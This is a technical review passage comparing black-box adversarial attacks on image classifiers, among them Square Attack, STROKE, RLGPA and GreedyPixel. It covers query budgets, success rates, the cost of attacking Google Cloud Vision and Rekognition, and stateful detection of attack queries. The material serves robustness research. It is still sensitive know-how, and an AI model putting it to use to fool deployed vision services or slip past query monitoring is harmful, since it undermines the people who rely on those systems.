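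The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and each cover 5% of the area. The width falls to 35 pixels after ten queries and to 3 after 8,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare this with how gradient attacks reduce their step size.

The attack uses squares because convolutional networks apply small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, at every position in the picture. A changed area has the largest possible effect on a filter's output only if the filter fits entirely inside it. A 6 by 6 square holds a 3 by 3 filter in 16 positions, while a 3 by 12 strip of the same area holds it in only 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, a shape as close as possible to a square holds the filter in the most positions.

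They also measured how much each choice contributes, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and an undefended ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05. Every version eventually succeeded on every picture, but the average number of queries varied widely.

| Area changed at each step | Signs | Start | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | separate for each value | stripes | 401 |
| Scattered pixels | one per colour | stripes | 339 |
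| Square | separate for each value | stripes | 153 |
| Rectangle | one per colour | stripes | 93 |
| Square | one per colour | random noise | 91 |
| Square | one per colour | stripes | 73 |

Grouping the pixels matters most, much more than the exact shape of the group, since rectangles need only 20 more queries than squares. These results suggest that searching one pixel at a time is an inefficient way to use a small change limit, at least on an undefended network and without a surrogate for choosing which pixels to try first.

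Square Attack also did better than the parsimonious attack and SimBA. On another ImageNet network, Inception v3, it needed 197 queries on average, compared with 722 for the parsimonious attack. On VGG-16 its median was a single query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the pictures on which the attack succeeded. For the comparison with SimBA, Andriushchenko and colleagues limited the length of the total change to 5. On ResNet-50, the wave version of SimBA then failed on 12.7% of pictures and Square Attack on 0.7%. On the pictures where both succeeded, Square Attack needed about half as many queries, 287 compared with 563.

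The difference was even larger on a defended network for handwritten digits, where gradient masking hinders PGD. With changes limited to a total length of 2.5 and attacks to 10,000 queries, SimBA left robust accuracy at 75.8%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Square Attack starts with changes at the length limit and then only moves them around, instead of approaching the limit in small permanent steps as SimBA does.

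The search chooses its squares at random and keeps no record of what it has tried, so it cannot detect when it has reached a coordinate-wise minimum, and near the end most of its squares may be useless. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant with separate signs approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, but only for a smooth loss and with no limit on the change.

### Strokes in plain sight

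All the changes in Square Attack stay within ε. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit and restricts the area changed instead. The attack paints thin rectangles of solid colour over the picture that look like scratches or pen marks. Anyone can see them, so the attack is useful when the attacker needs a wrong label but does not need to hide the change.

In the main test, each stroke is 24 pixels long and 2 pixels wide, with a random position, angle and colour. The search has two stages.

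- **Adding.** The search tries 25 random strokes, one query each, and keeps the one that gives the right class the lowest score. It does so even if all 25 raise the score above its previous level.
- **Refining.** Once the strokes cover enough of the picture, the search removes one, tries 25 replacements, and accepts a replacement only if the score falls below its previous level. Otherwise the old stroke goes back.

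The loose rule in the first stage does less harm than it would in SimBA, because refining can later replace a bad stroke. A stroke covers 48 pixels, about 0.1% of an ImageNet picture. Covering 2% takes about 21 strokes if they don't overlap, so the first stage lasts about 525 queries unless the attack succeeds earlier.

At a nominal 2% of the area, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of 500 ImageNet pictures against an undefended ResNet-50, averaging 796 queries per picture. That average counts each failure as the full 10,000 queries, so the successful attacks averaged about 650. Gupta and colleagues also ran two other attacks on the same pictures and hardware.

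| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT, which evolves several irregular patches | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS, the single-patch version of Sparse-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

The 2% is nominal because STROKE switches to refining when the average coverage of the whole batch reaches 2%, without limiting each picture. Pictures that the network already mislabels get no more strokes but still count towards the average, so the harder pictures can end up with more than 2% covered. The refining stage doesn't check the area at all. The other two attacks kept to their own area limits, so STROKE's higher success rate may come partly from covering more of the hardest pictures. Its hundredfold speed advantage over IMPACT is much too large to explain this way. In targeted attacks on the same network, STROKE succeeded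 on 43.0% of pictures, compared with the 57.8% that IMPACT's own paper reports.

Refining helps most when the area is small. With slightly shorter strokes, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage, but only from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. Part of this gain may come from the additional queries, since the version without refining stopped when the first stage ended. The number of tries per stroke matters less. Success rose from 95.4% with 10 tries to 98.4% with 25 and 99.8% with 50, although 50 tries also raised the average number of queries to 948. The strokes don't have to be thin, since circles of roughly the same area succeeded on 96.8% of pictures.

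STROKE had a 100% success rate against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 4/255, and needed only 243 queries on average. Such training covers small changes spread over the whole picture, whereas a stroke changes a few pixels by a large amount. PatchGuard, a defence built for visible patches, did better when paired with a network that processes only small regions at a time. STROKE succeeded against this combination on 55.2% of pictures and needed 4,817 queries on average.

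### When only the label comes back

None of these searches works if the classifier returns only its top label, because the attacker then can't measure the margin. Like the Boundary Attack, label-only searches that aim to change few values start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. They restore some of the original colours and keep the restored colours if the label is still wrong. The image therefore remains adversarial as it becomes steadily more like the original.

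Pointwise, an attack from 2019, applies this rule greedily to one part of the image after another. It works almost in reverse compared with GreedyPixel, since the number of changed values can never rise, but it can get stuck in a similar way. Restoring either of two pixels alone may bring back the right label even though restoring both together would not, and a search that tests them separately will leave both changed.

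Testing small parts is also slow when the starting image differs from the original almost everywhere. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores values in groups, with one query per group. A group normally contains 0.2% of the values still changed. On ImageNet, that is about 300 colour values at the start if all of them differ, and one when 500 or fewer remain. After at most 32 tests, the attack forms new groups from the values still changed.

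A small neural network chooses how to form the groups. It can halve or double their size, and it can start with the smallest changes, the largest changes, or the values that have been in the fewest failed tests. It learns from one picture to the next which choices restore the most values per query.

Zhou and colleagues report the median share of colour values that still differ from the original when the queries run out.

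| Test | Queries | RLGPA | Pointwise | SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 500 | 0.26% | 0.59% | 2.15% |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 5,000 | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 1,000 | 8.69% | 42.24% | 2.10% |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 2,000 | 0.85% | 22.36% | 1.81% |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 20,000 | 0.34% | 65.64% | 0.70% |

SparseEvo evolves a set of masks that mark which values to restore. It does better than RLGPA in the targeted CIFAR-10 test at 1,000 queries but much worse at 2,000. The shares count colour values, so the share of pixels can be up to three times as high. RLGPA's 0.26% on CIFAR-10 is 8 of 3,072 values, which could lie in 3 to 8 pixels. Its 0.04% on ImageNet is about 60 values.

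The learned choices seem to contribute little. In a targeted test on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, RLGPA left a median of 24.5 values changed. A fixed rule left 25.5, and chance could easily explain the difference. This rule always used groups of the normal size and put the values with the fewest failures first. When Zhou and colleagues kept the same groups throughout the attack, the median rose to 128. Most of the benefit comes from regrouping the remaining values during the search, which an attacker could do without any learning.

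The table below compares these designs with GreedyPixel. A label gives an attacker much less information than a score, so the query counts in the last two rows, where the classifier returns only labels, are not directly comparable with the others.

| Attack | Unit changed | Queries per step | Acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | one pixel, each colour at ±ε | 8 | best of the eight, if the margin falls |
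| LocSearchAdv | five pixels | 10% of the pixel count in the first round, then up to about 500 | five best single tests, with no check of the combined change |
| SimBA | one colour value or one wave | 1 or 2 | first sign that lowers the right class's score |
| Parsimonious attack | one block in one colour, flipped between −ε and +ε | 1 for each gain measured | highest gain on the list, if above zero |
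| Square Attack | one random square | 1 | the margin falls |
| STROKE, adding | one new stroke | 25 | best of the 25, even if none helps |
| STROKE, refining | one replaced stroke | 25 | best of the 25, if the right class's score falls |
| Pointwise | one small part restored to the original | 1 | the label is still wrong |
| RLGPA | one group of colour values restored to the original | 1 | the label is still wrong |

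## Choosing the order of pixels and counting the queries

On an ImageNet picture, GreedyPixel's 20,000 queries reach only one pixel in twenty, so the attack depends heavily on which pixels come first.

### The priority map

Wang and colleagues call the order in which the attack visits pixels a priority map. The attacker makes the map using the surrogate model before sending anything to the target, so this step uses no queries.

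1. Run the surrogate on the original picture and compute its margin.
2. Compute the gradient of that margin, which has one entry for each colour value.
3. For each pixel, add up the absolute values of its red, green and blue entries.
4. Sort the pixels from the largest sum to the smallest.

With g for the surrogate's gradient, the sum for pixel p is

s(p) = |g_R(p)| + |g_G(p)| + |g_B(p)|

Here is an invented example with four pixels. Each entry is the change in the surrogate's margin, in thousandths, when a colour value rises by 1/255.

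| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue | Sum of absolute values | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| B | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 4 |
| D | 4.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1 |

Pixel D shows why the sum must use absolute values. Its signed entries add up to only 1.0, but the attacker can lower red and raise green at the same time, and both changes reduce the margin. Under the linear approximation, the best of the eight candidates reduces the margin by ε times the sum of absolute values.

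If the surrogate is the target itself, the search visits the pixels with the largest predicted drops first. Wang and colleagues call this order optimal, but it is optimal only while the gradient stays as it was on the original picture. Every accepted change alters the gradient a little, so the order slowly goes out of date. The attacker can recompute the map during the search, but in Wang and colleagues' tests this lowered the success rate while slightly reducing distortion.

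### A list without repeats

Part of the case for a priority map has nothing to do with gradients. Suppose the search drew a pixel at random for each visit and could draw the same one again. Near the end of a pass, almost every draw would land on a pixel it had already visited. With one pixel left out of M, the search would need M draws on average to hit it. Covering all M pixels takes

M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

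draws on average, which is slightly more than M ln M. For a CIFAR-10 picture that is about 7,700 draws instead of 1,024, and for an ImageNet picture about 572,000 instead of 50,176.

These figures overstate the benefit, because most attacks end long before a full pass and repeats are rare early on. GreedyPixel visits about 250 pixels in an average attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. With repeats allowed, 250 draws would reach about 222 different pixels, and 2,500 draws on ImageNet would reach about 2,440. A shuffled list also avoids repeats, so testing whether the surrogate's gradient is useful requires comparing the priority map with a shuffled list.

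### When another model's order helps

The surrogate's gradient differs from the target's, but Wang and colleagues argue that the surrogate's pixel order still beats a random one if the two gradients at a pixel point in broadly the same direction. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when the directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite. They expect the drop in the target's margin to grow with ε × cosine × s(p).

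That condition suits an attack that copies the surrogate's signs, but GreedyPixel takes only the order from the surrogate and finds the signs with its eight queries. If the target's gradient at pixel D is exactly opposite to the surrogate's, the cosine is −1, and copying the surrogate's signs at ε = 4/255 would raise the target's margin by about 0.036. The eight queries find the opposite signs, which lower the margin by about 0.036, so it was right to put D first. If the target's gradient at pixel B points in the same direction as the surrogate's but is 20 times smaller, the cosine is 1, but visiting B lowers the margin by only about 0.0012.

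The order is therefore useful only if the pixels with large gradients on the surrogate also have large gradients on the target, whatever their signs. This is a weaker requirement than agreement on signs. Two networks may both respond strongly to the edge of a bird's wing, yet brightening it may raise the score for "robin" on one and lower it on the other.

Wang and colleagues choose adversarially trained surrogates because, they argue, the gradients of these models concentrate on object edges and textures, which other networks also rely on.

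### Surrogates against a random order

The test of the priority map used 1,000 pictures from each dataset and two undefended targets, with ε = 4/255 and at most 20,000 queries per picture. The random order is a shuffled list. LPIPS measures how far apart the original and altered pictures are in a neural network's features, and is 0 for identical pictures.

| Target | Source of the order | Average queries | Success rate | LPIPS |
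|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | the target's own gradient | 1,510 | 100.0% | 0.0001 |
| | PreActResNet-18, first version | 1,997 | 100.0% | 0.0002 |
| | PreActResNet-18, second version | 2,052 | 100.0% | 0.0002 |
| | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 2,040 | 100.0% | 0.0002 |
| | random | 2,220 | 100.0% | 0.0001 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | the target's own gradient | 7,826 | 86.1% | 0.0005 |
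| | ConvNeXt | 13,152 | 60.0% | 0.0002 |
| | Swin | 13,242 | 59.2% | 0.0003 |
| | ResNet-18 | 13,563 | 57.6% | 0.0002 |
| | random | 14,149 | 54.9% | 0.0004 |

Ordering the pixels with any of the six surrogates takes slightly fewer queries than the random order. On CIFAR-10, the best surrogate saves 10% of the queries, or 28 pixel visits per picture, while the target's own gradient saves 32%. Success is 100% in every row because 20,000 queries allow more than two full passes, so the order affects only how soon the attack succeeds.

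On ImageNet the attack runs out of queries early, and the order of pixels also affects how often it succeeds. With the best surrogate's order, it succeeded on 51 more pictures than with a random order, which is more than chance would usually produce. The three surrogates' results differ by at most 24 pictures, which could be chance. With the order from the target's own gradient, it succeeded on 312 more pictures than with a random order, so the best surrogate gave about a sixth of the possible improvement. GreedyPixel reaches 54.9% success with a random order, so most of its success without the target's gradient comes from its queries.

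A bigger surrogate doesn't seem to help. RaWideResNet-70-16 is much deeper than the two PreActResNet-18 models, but its pixel order was no better than theirs. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests gradient rankings more harshly by letting GreedyPixel change only the first k pixels of the target's own order.

The LPIPS scores give little support to the idea that a surrogate's order makes the changes harder to see. On ImageNet the surrogates score 0.0002 or 0.0003 and the random order 0.0004, but on CIFAR-10 the surrogates score 0.0002 and the random order 0.0001. These differences are close to the rounding of the published figures. Wang and colleagues say that adversarially trained surrogates give better visual quality than ordinary ones, but they tested no ordinary surrogate and used the random order as a stand-in.

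### What larger pictures cost

Wang and colleagues also varied the query cap, again at ε = 4/255, and added ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. A pass over one of these takes 32,768 queries, compared with 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 401,408 for a full-sized ImageNet picture. Each cap allows one pixel visit per eight queries.

| Picture | Query cap | Pixel visits | Passes | Success rate | Average queries |
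|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 5,000 | 625 | 0.61 | 92.6% | 1,863 |
| | 10,000 | 1,250 | 1.22 | 99.6% | 1,993 |
| | 15,000 | 1,875 | 1.83 | 100.0% | 1,997 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 10,000 | 1,250 | 0.31 | 94.9% | 2,687 |
| | 20,000 | 2,500 | 0.61 | 98.8% | 2,957 |
| | 50,000 | 6,250 | 1.53 | 99.7% | 3,108 |
| | 100,000 | 12,500 | 3.05 | 100.0% | 3,259 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 0.05 | 60.0% | 13,152 |
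| | 50,000 | 6,250 | 0.12 | 89.2% | 19,598 |
| | 100,000 | 12,500 | 0.25 | 98.1% | 21,816 |
| | 200,000 | 25,000 | 0.50 | 99.6% | 22,617 |
| | 400,000 | 50,000 | 1.00 | 99.9% | 23,003 |

The 60.0% success rate on full-sized ImageNet pictures is thus mostly due to the query limit. The attack succeeds on 89.2% of pictures with 50,000 queries, and on all but one in 1,000 with 400,000, which is just short of a full pass. The gains shrink quickly as the limit rises. Raising it from 20,000 to 50,000 adds 292 successes, while raising it from 100,000 to 400,000 adds 18.

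Larger pictures take more queries because each pixel is a smaller part of the picture, and changing it usually moves the margin less. However, the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of pixels. A full-sized ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture but takes about 12 times as many queries when the query cap is high enough for nearly every attack to succeed. An average attack visits about 24% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 and 6% on full-sized ImageNet. The datasets and networks also differ, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of size.

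The target network can affect the success rate more than the order of pixels does. With the ConvNeXt order and 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel succeeded on 84.7% of ImageNet pictures against VGG-19 but only 37.8% against a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

Wang and colleagues describe the number of queries needed for high-resolution pictures as an open problem. They considered maps that rank groups of pixels, such as regions, edges or areas of attention, but rejected them because the search would still have to work through every pixel in a group. The parsimonious attack and Square Attack avoid this by testing a change to a whole group with one query. The parsimonious attack achieved its 81.3% success rate at ε = 0.01 with half of GreedyPixel's query budget and a tighter limit on how much each pixel could change, though against a different network.

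### Averages that include the failures

The CIFAR-10 rows show whether the average number of queries Wang and colleagues report covers all attacks or only the successful ones.

The averages must include the failed attacks. If they covered only successes, the 926 pictures that succeeded with a cap of 5,000 queries would have used about 1,725,000 queries in total, at 1,863 each. The 996 that succeeded with a cap of 10,000 would have used about 1,985,000, at 1,993 each. The first 926 pictures used the same number of queries in both runs, so the other 70 would account for the difference of 260,000, or about 3,700 queries each. But those 70 attacks had failed at 5,000 queries, so each needed more than that.

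The figures are consistent if each failure is counted at the cap. The 74 failures in the first row then account for 370,000 queries, which leaves about 1,610 for each success. The 70 pictures on which the attack succeeded only with the higher cap took about 6,600 queries each, which is between 5,000 and 10,000, as it should be. The last four took about 11,000 each, which is more than one pass, so the attack succeeded on them only because the search returned to pixels it had already visited.

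The same method works for full-sized ImageNet pictures. The 600 attacks that succeed within 20,000 queries take about 8,600 on average, and the next 292 take about 31,000. The reported average of 13,152 is well above the first figure because it counts each of the 400 failures as 20,000 queries. It is well below 23,003, the average when nearly every attack runs until it succeeds, because the 20,000-query cap cuts short the attacks that need the most queries.

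This affects comparisons between attacks. GFCS, which follows the gradients of surrogate models and checks its steps against the target's scores, succeeded on 42.2% of pictures on the same ImageNet network and averaged 12,217 queries, close to GreedyPixel's average. If Wang and colleagues counted its failures in the same way, GFCS needed only about 1,600 queries per success, compared with 8,600 for GreedyPixel. GFCS either succeeds quickly or fails, while GreedyPixel succeeds on more pictures as its budget grows, so an attacker limited to 2,000 queries might do better with GFCS.

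Even when every attack succeeds, a few difficult images can raise the average number of queries, so Guo and colleagues recommend the median. On ImageNet, SimBA's average was 1,665 queries and its median was 944.

### Eight queries at once, or four

The eight candidates for a pixel don't depend on one another, so the attacker can run them through the network in one batch. This is harder with SimBA, which tries lowering a value only after raising it has failed. Batching makes GreedyPixel fast. On CIFAR-10, it took 1.8 seconds per picture, while MCG, an attack that uses a trained generator network, took 3.7 seconds even though it made only 745 queries.

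Batching does not reduce the number of queries, and a commercial service charges for each one. Google Cloud bills its vision service by the image, with the first 1,000 units each month free. Guo and colleagues quote a 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 images. At that price, 23,003 queries would cost about $35, and a full pass over an ImageNet picture would cost about $600.

If the effects of the three colours were additive, the attacker could use four queries per pixel instead of eight, by testing one candidate and then switching each colour in turn. The numbers below come from the earlier single-pixel example, where the search tried all eight combinations.

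| Candidate | Red | Green | Blue | Margin | Difference from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 116 | 60 | 196 | 0.691 | |
| Red switched | 124 | 60 | 196 | 0.715 | +0.024 |
| Green switched | 116 | 68 | 196 | 0.683 | −0.008 |
| Blue switched | 116 | 60 | 204 | 0.694 | +0.003 |

Only switching green lowers the margin, so the best candidate has only green switched, as the full search also found. Adding the differences predicts the other four margins too. With all three colours switched, the predicted margin is 0.691 + 0.024 − 0.008 + 0.003 = 0.710, and the actual margin was 0.711.

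Three queries would be enough if the margin were linear. With four, the margin may curve within each colour, as long as the colours don't interact. Guo and colleagues found that the score changes almost linearly, on average, with the size of a step in a single colour value. This supports linearity within each colour, but doesn't show whether the colours interact.

When two or three switches each lower the margin, the best combination is not among the four tested, and the attacker needs a fifth query to confirm that it beats the current picture. If every combination were equally likely to win, this would happen about half the time, for an average of 4.5 queries per pixel. The attacker could then reach about 4,400 ImageNet pixels with 20,000 queries, instead of 2,500. The eight-query search needs about 35,500 queries to reach as many. If the shorter search chose combinations equally well, its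 success rate at 20,000 queries would lie between the 60.0% that the eight-query search achieves with 20,000 queries and the 89.2% it achieves with 50,000. The gain could well exceed the 5.1 percentage points that the best surrogate adds over a random order.

### Two commercial services

Wang and colleagues lowered the correct class's score on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition with at most 400 queries. That cap allowed 50 pixel visits, which cover less than 0.1% of an ImageNet picture. They set no limit on how much a pixel's colour could change, so these attacks are quite different from the ones that limit the change to 4/255.

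They do not report how many pictures they tried or the attack's success rate. They also report no run with a random order, although the order should matter greatly when the search reaches only the first 50 pixels on the list. In their own tests on ResNet-50, also with no limit on colours, GreedyPixel needed 980 queries on average to change the label, so a cap of 400 would probably have been too low for many of those pictures.

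A falling score is also weaker evidence on such a service than on a laboratory classifier. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google's service returns a list of labels whose length varies by picture, rather than a score for every class. A label that drops off the list could look like a score of zero even if the service's internal score is higher.

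The listed scores don't add up to 100%. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a photograph of camera equipment received 87% for "Camera Accessory" and 82% for "Product". Lowering the first label's score may therefore leave another correct label on top. The SimBA test avoided this by requiring the attack to remove all three original top labels.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a fuller test on Google Cloud Vision. Its attack builds candidate pictures on 20 surrogate models and uses the service's answers to choose between them. It changed the top label on 91% of 100 ImageNet pictures that the service had labelled correctly, with an average of 2.9 queries. The change limit was 12/255, three times GreedyPixel's usual limit, and changing the top label is easier than removing three. Even so, an attacker with good surrogates may need far fewer queries than a pixel-by-pixel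 search.

Long searches are also easier to notice. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes that a service record recent queries and look for runs of very similar pictures. In its tests, a neural network trained to measure similarity easily detected the leading black-box attacks of the time. GreedyPixel's queries should be extremely similar, because the eight candidates for a pixel differ in at most three of 150,528 colour values. Wang and colleagues themselves mention the risk that a deployed system will block the queries. Such monitoring can also flag harmless users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that stills from a security camera also look almost identical.

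## Comparison with gradient attacks when every pixel may change slightly

Wang and colleagues say that GreedyPixel comes close to the strength of a white-box attack. To test this, they set the change limit at 4/255 and attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with GreedyPixel, two gradient attacks (APGD and AutoAttack), and several black-box attacks. One version of GreedyPixel took its pixel order from the target's gradient and had no query limit, while the other took its order from a surrogate and was limited to 20,000 queries.

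### How APGD and AutoAttack work

APGD is PGD with a step size that starts at 2ε and is then adjusted automatically, so the user sets only the number of steps. Croce and Hein wanted long steps early, to explore the allowed changes, and short ones later, to improve the best picture so far. With 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the previous check did not and the best loss has not improved since that check.

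AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a success if any of them changes the label:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn, with another loss called DLR.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that gives a wrong label, again for nine classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each picture, so AutoAttack tries them all. On ImageNet it tries the nine with the highest scores.

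DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". It divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and reverses the sign:

DLR(x) = −m(x) / (Z₍₁₎(x) − Z₍₃₎(x))

For a picture of a cat with logits of 3.0, 2.0 and 0.0, the margin is 1.0 and DLR is −1.0/3.0, or about −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 10 would raise the margin to 10 but leave the network's labels and DLR unchanged. Such scaling can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. When APGD targets a chosen class, it uses that class's logit in the margin and the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in the gap.

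When one of the four attacks fails, another can still succeed. Croce and Hein tested a defended CIFAR-10 network that labelled 79.28% of unmodified images correctly. FAB fooled it on none of those images, while APGD with DLR reduced robust accuracy to 32.34%. Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together to 18.50%. RobustBench now lists a robust accuracy of 7.40% for this network, after one run of APGD and 30 of Square Attack.

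On other networks, the black-box attack, Square Attack, adds nothing. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a test of a defended ImageNet model on 5,000 pictures. The two versions of APGD failed on 2,345 of them. FAB then succeeded on one of these, and Square Attack succeeded on none of the remaining 2,344.

For all but one of 49 defended models with no random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the defence's own paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's continued popularity as a benchmark to its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks.

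Running all four attacks on a picture that withstands them takes about 10,700 forward passes, if a backward pass counts as two. That is roughly half of GreedyPixel's 20,000 queries. The two versions of APGD account for 3,000 of the passes, FAB for at least 2,700 and Square Attack for 5,000.

### When GreedyPixel also has the gradient

When GreedyPixel used the target's gradient to order the pixels, it succeeded on every picture against all four undefended networks. AutoAttack did too, and APGD missed only one picture in 1,000 on ResNet-50. These success rates are too close to show which attack is strongest, since even a perfect score on 1,000 pictures is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. A tighter change limit, such as 1/255, might have shown a difference between the attacks.

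The attacks do differ in speed. The table shows the average number of seconds per picture.

| Target | APGD | AutoAttack | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 23.2 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base | 2.6 | 2.6 | 63.4 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 26.2 |

AutoAttack takes hardly any longer than APGD, which suggests that its first attack nearly always succeeded and left few images for the other three. The most relevant comparison for GreedyPixel on these networks is therefore with APGD.

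GreedyPixel had a small lead on CIFAR-10, but it made about 1,500 queries per picture when it took its pixel order from this network's gradient. 100 steps of APGD take about as much computation as 300 queries. Batching helps GreedyPixel, which also stops as soon as the label changes, whereas APGD as Croce and Hein describe it always takes all its steps.

On ImageNet, GreedyPixel is 9 to 29 times slower than AutoAttack because it changes only one pixel at a time. In the ResNet-50 run with a 20,000-query cap, 7,826 queries took 16.4 seconds, so 23.2 seconds is enough for about 11,000. Some pictures needed more than 20,000, since GreedyPixel succeeded on only 86.1% under the cap, even with the target's own pixel order. Its perfect score on ResNet-50 therefore depends on having no cap.

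### When GreedyPixel has only the scores

GreedyPixel succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture without the target's gradient. Even with a cap of about 10,000 queries per picture, it succeeded on 99.6%, so the claim of near white-box strength holds for this undefended network from about that cap upward.

The claim does not hold on ImageNet with a cap of 20,000 queries. GreedyPixel succeeded on 38–85% of pictures, depending on the network, while AutoAttack succeeded on all of them. On ResNet-50, GreedyPixel came within two percentage points of AutoAttack only when Wang and colleagues raised the cap to 100,000. They did not test higher caps on the other two networks, so nobody knows how many queries GreedyPixel would need to come that close on the vision transformer.

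The strongest other black-box attack on CIFAR-10 was MCG, which learns from one picture to the next. It first trains a generator network on a surrogate to propose a change for each picture, then adjusts the generator using the target's outputs when it attacks a new one. On ImageNet, the main competitor was GFCS, which follows surrogate gradients. The table's figures for queries per success are estimates that count each failure as 20,000 queries, as Wang and colleagues' averages for GreedyPixel do.

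| Target | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Queries per success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | GreedyPixel | 100.0% | 1,997 | 1,997 | 1.8 |
| | MCG | 99.5% | 745 | about 650 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | GreedyPixel | 60.0% | 13,152 | about 8,600 | 26.1 |
| | GFCS | 42.2% | 12,217 | about 1,600 | 259.1 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base | GreedyPixel | 37.8% | 16,096 | about 9,700 | 65.0 |
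| | GFCS | 24.0% | 15,769 | about 2,400 | 347.3 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | GreedyPixel | 84.7% | 6,662 | about 4,300 | 13.2 |
| | GFCS | 71.5% | 6,198 | about 700 | 125.0 |

MCG is the better choice on CIFAR-10 for an attacker who pays for each query. It used just over a third as many queries as GreedyPixel and failed on only five pictures in 1,000. GreedyPixel needs no trained generator and took half as long per picture, which matters more when the attacker can run the target classifier on their own computer.

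GreedyPixel beats GFCS on ImageNet by 13 to 18 percentage points, much more than chance would produce with 1,000 pictures. But when GFCS succeeded, it took only a sixth to a quarter as many queries, so an attacker could try it first and then use GreedyPixel on the pictures where it failed.

The choice of surrogate may have favoured GreedyPixel. Wang and colleagues used the same surrogate for every attack that needs one, and a poor match with the target hurts GreedyPixel less than attacks that also take their changes from the surrogate. SQBA, for example, succeeded on 13.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures with that surrogate but on 84.3% when the surrogate was the target itself. Transfer-only attacks, which make no queries, did badly on most of the networks for the same reason. A surrogate closer to the target might also have narrowed the gap between GFCS and GreedyPixel.

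A more serious weakness is that this comparison leaves out Square Attack, SimBA and the parsimonious attack. None of them needs a surrogate, and all three were well known by 2025. Wang and colleagues used Square Attack to make training examples for a detector, but did not run it as a separate black-box attack. AutoAttack includes it, but with only 5,000 queries, and AutoAttack's combined result doesn't show how Square Attack would have done alone.

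Published results for these attacks are hard to compare with GreedyPixel's because the networks and change limits differ. Still, the parsimonious attack had a high success rate on ImageNet with half the query budget and a tighter change limit, so Wang and colleagues' claim that GreedyPixel is the strongest black-box attack to date is doubtful. Testing both attacks on ResNet-50 with a change limit of 4/255 would show which is stronger on that network.

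### Models trained to resist attacks

Wang and colleagues also attacked three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The first is a WideResNet-28-10 that a different team, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), trained with 20 million generated images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. The second is a WideResNet-82-8 that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained with 300 million generated images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The third is XCiT-S12, a vision transformer from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*.

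Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of all adversarial examples that the model gets wrong, so a picture mislabelled before the attack seems to count as a success. RobustBench's accuracy figures show how many such errors to expect. The table gives the share of pictures that each model mislabels. The last column, also from RobustBench, shows AutoAttack's result at twice the change limit.

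| Model | No attack | MCG, 4/255 | GreedyPixel, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 7.6% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32.7% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 6.9% | 13.3% | 14.0% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | 9.9% | 20.0% | 21.3% | 21.8% | 43.9% |

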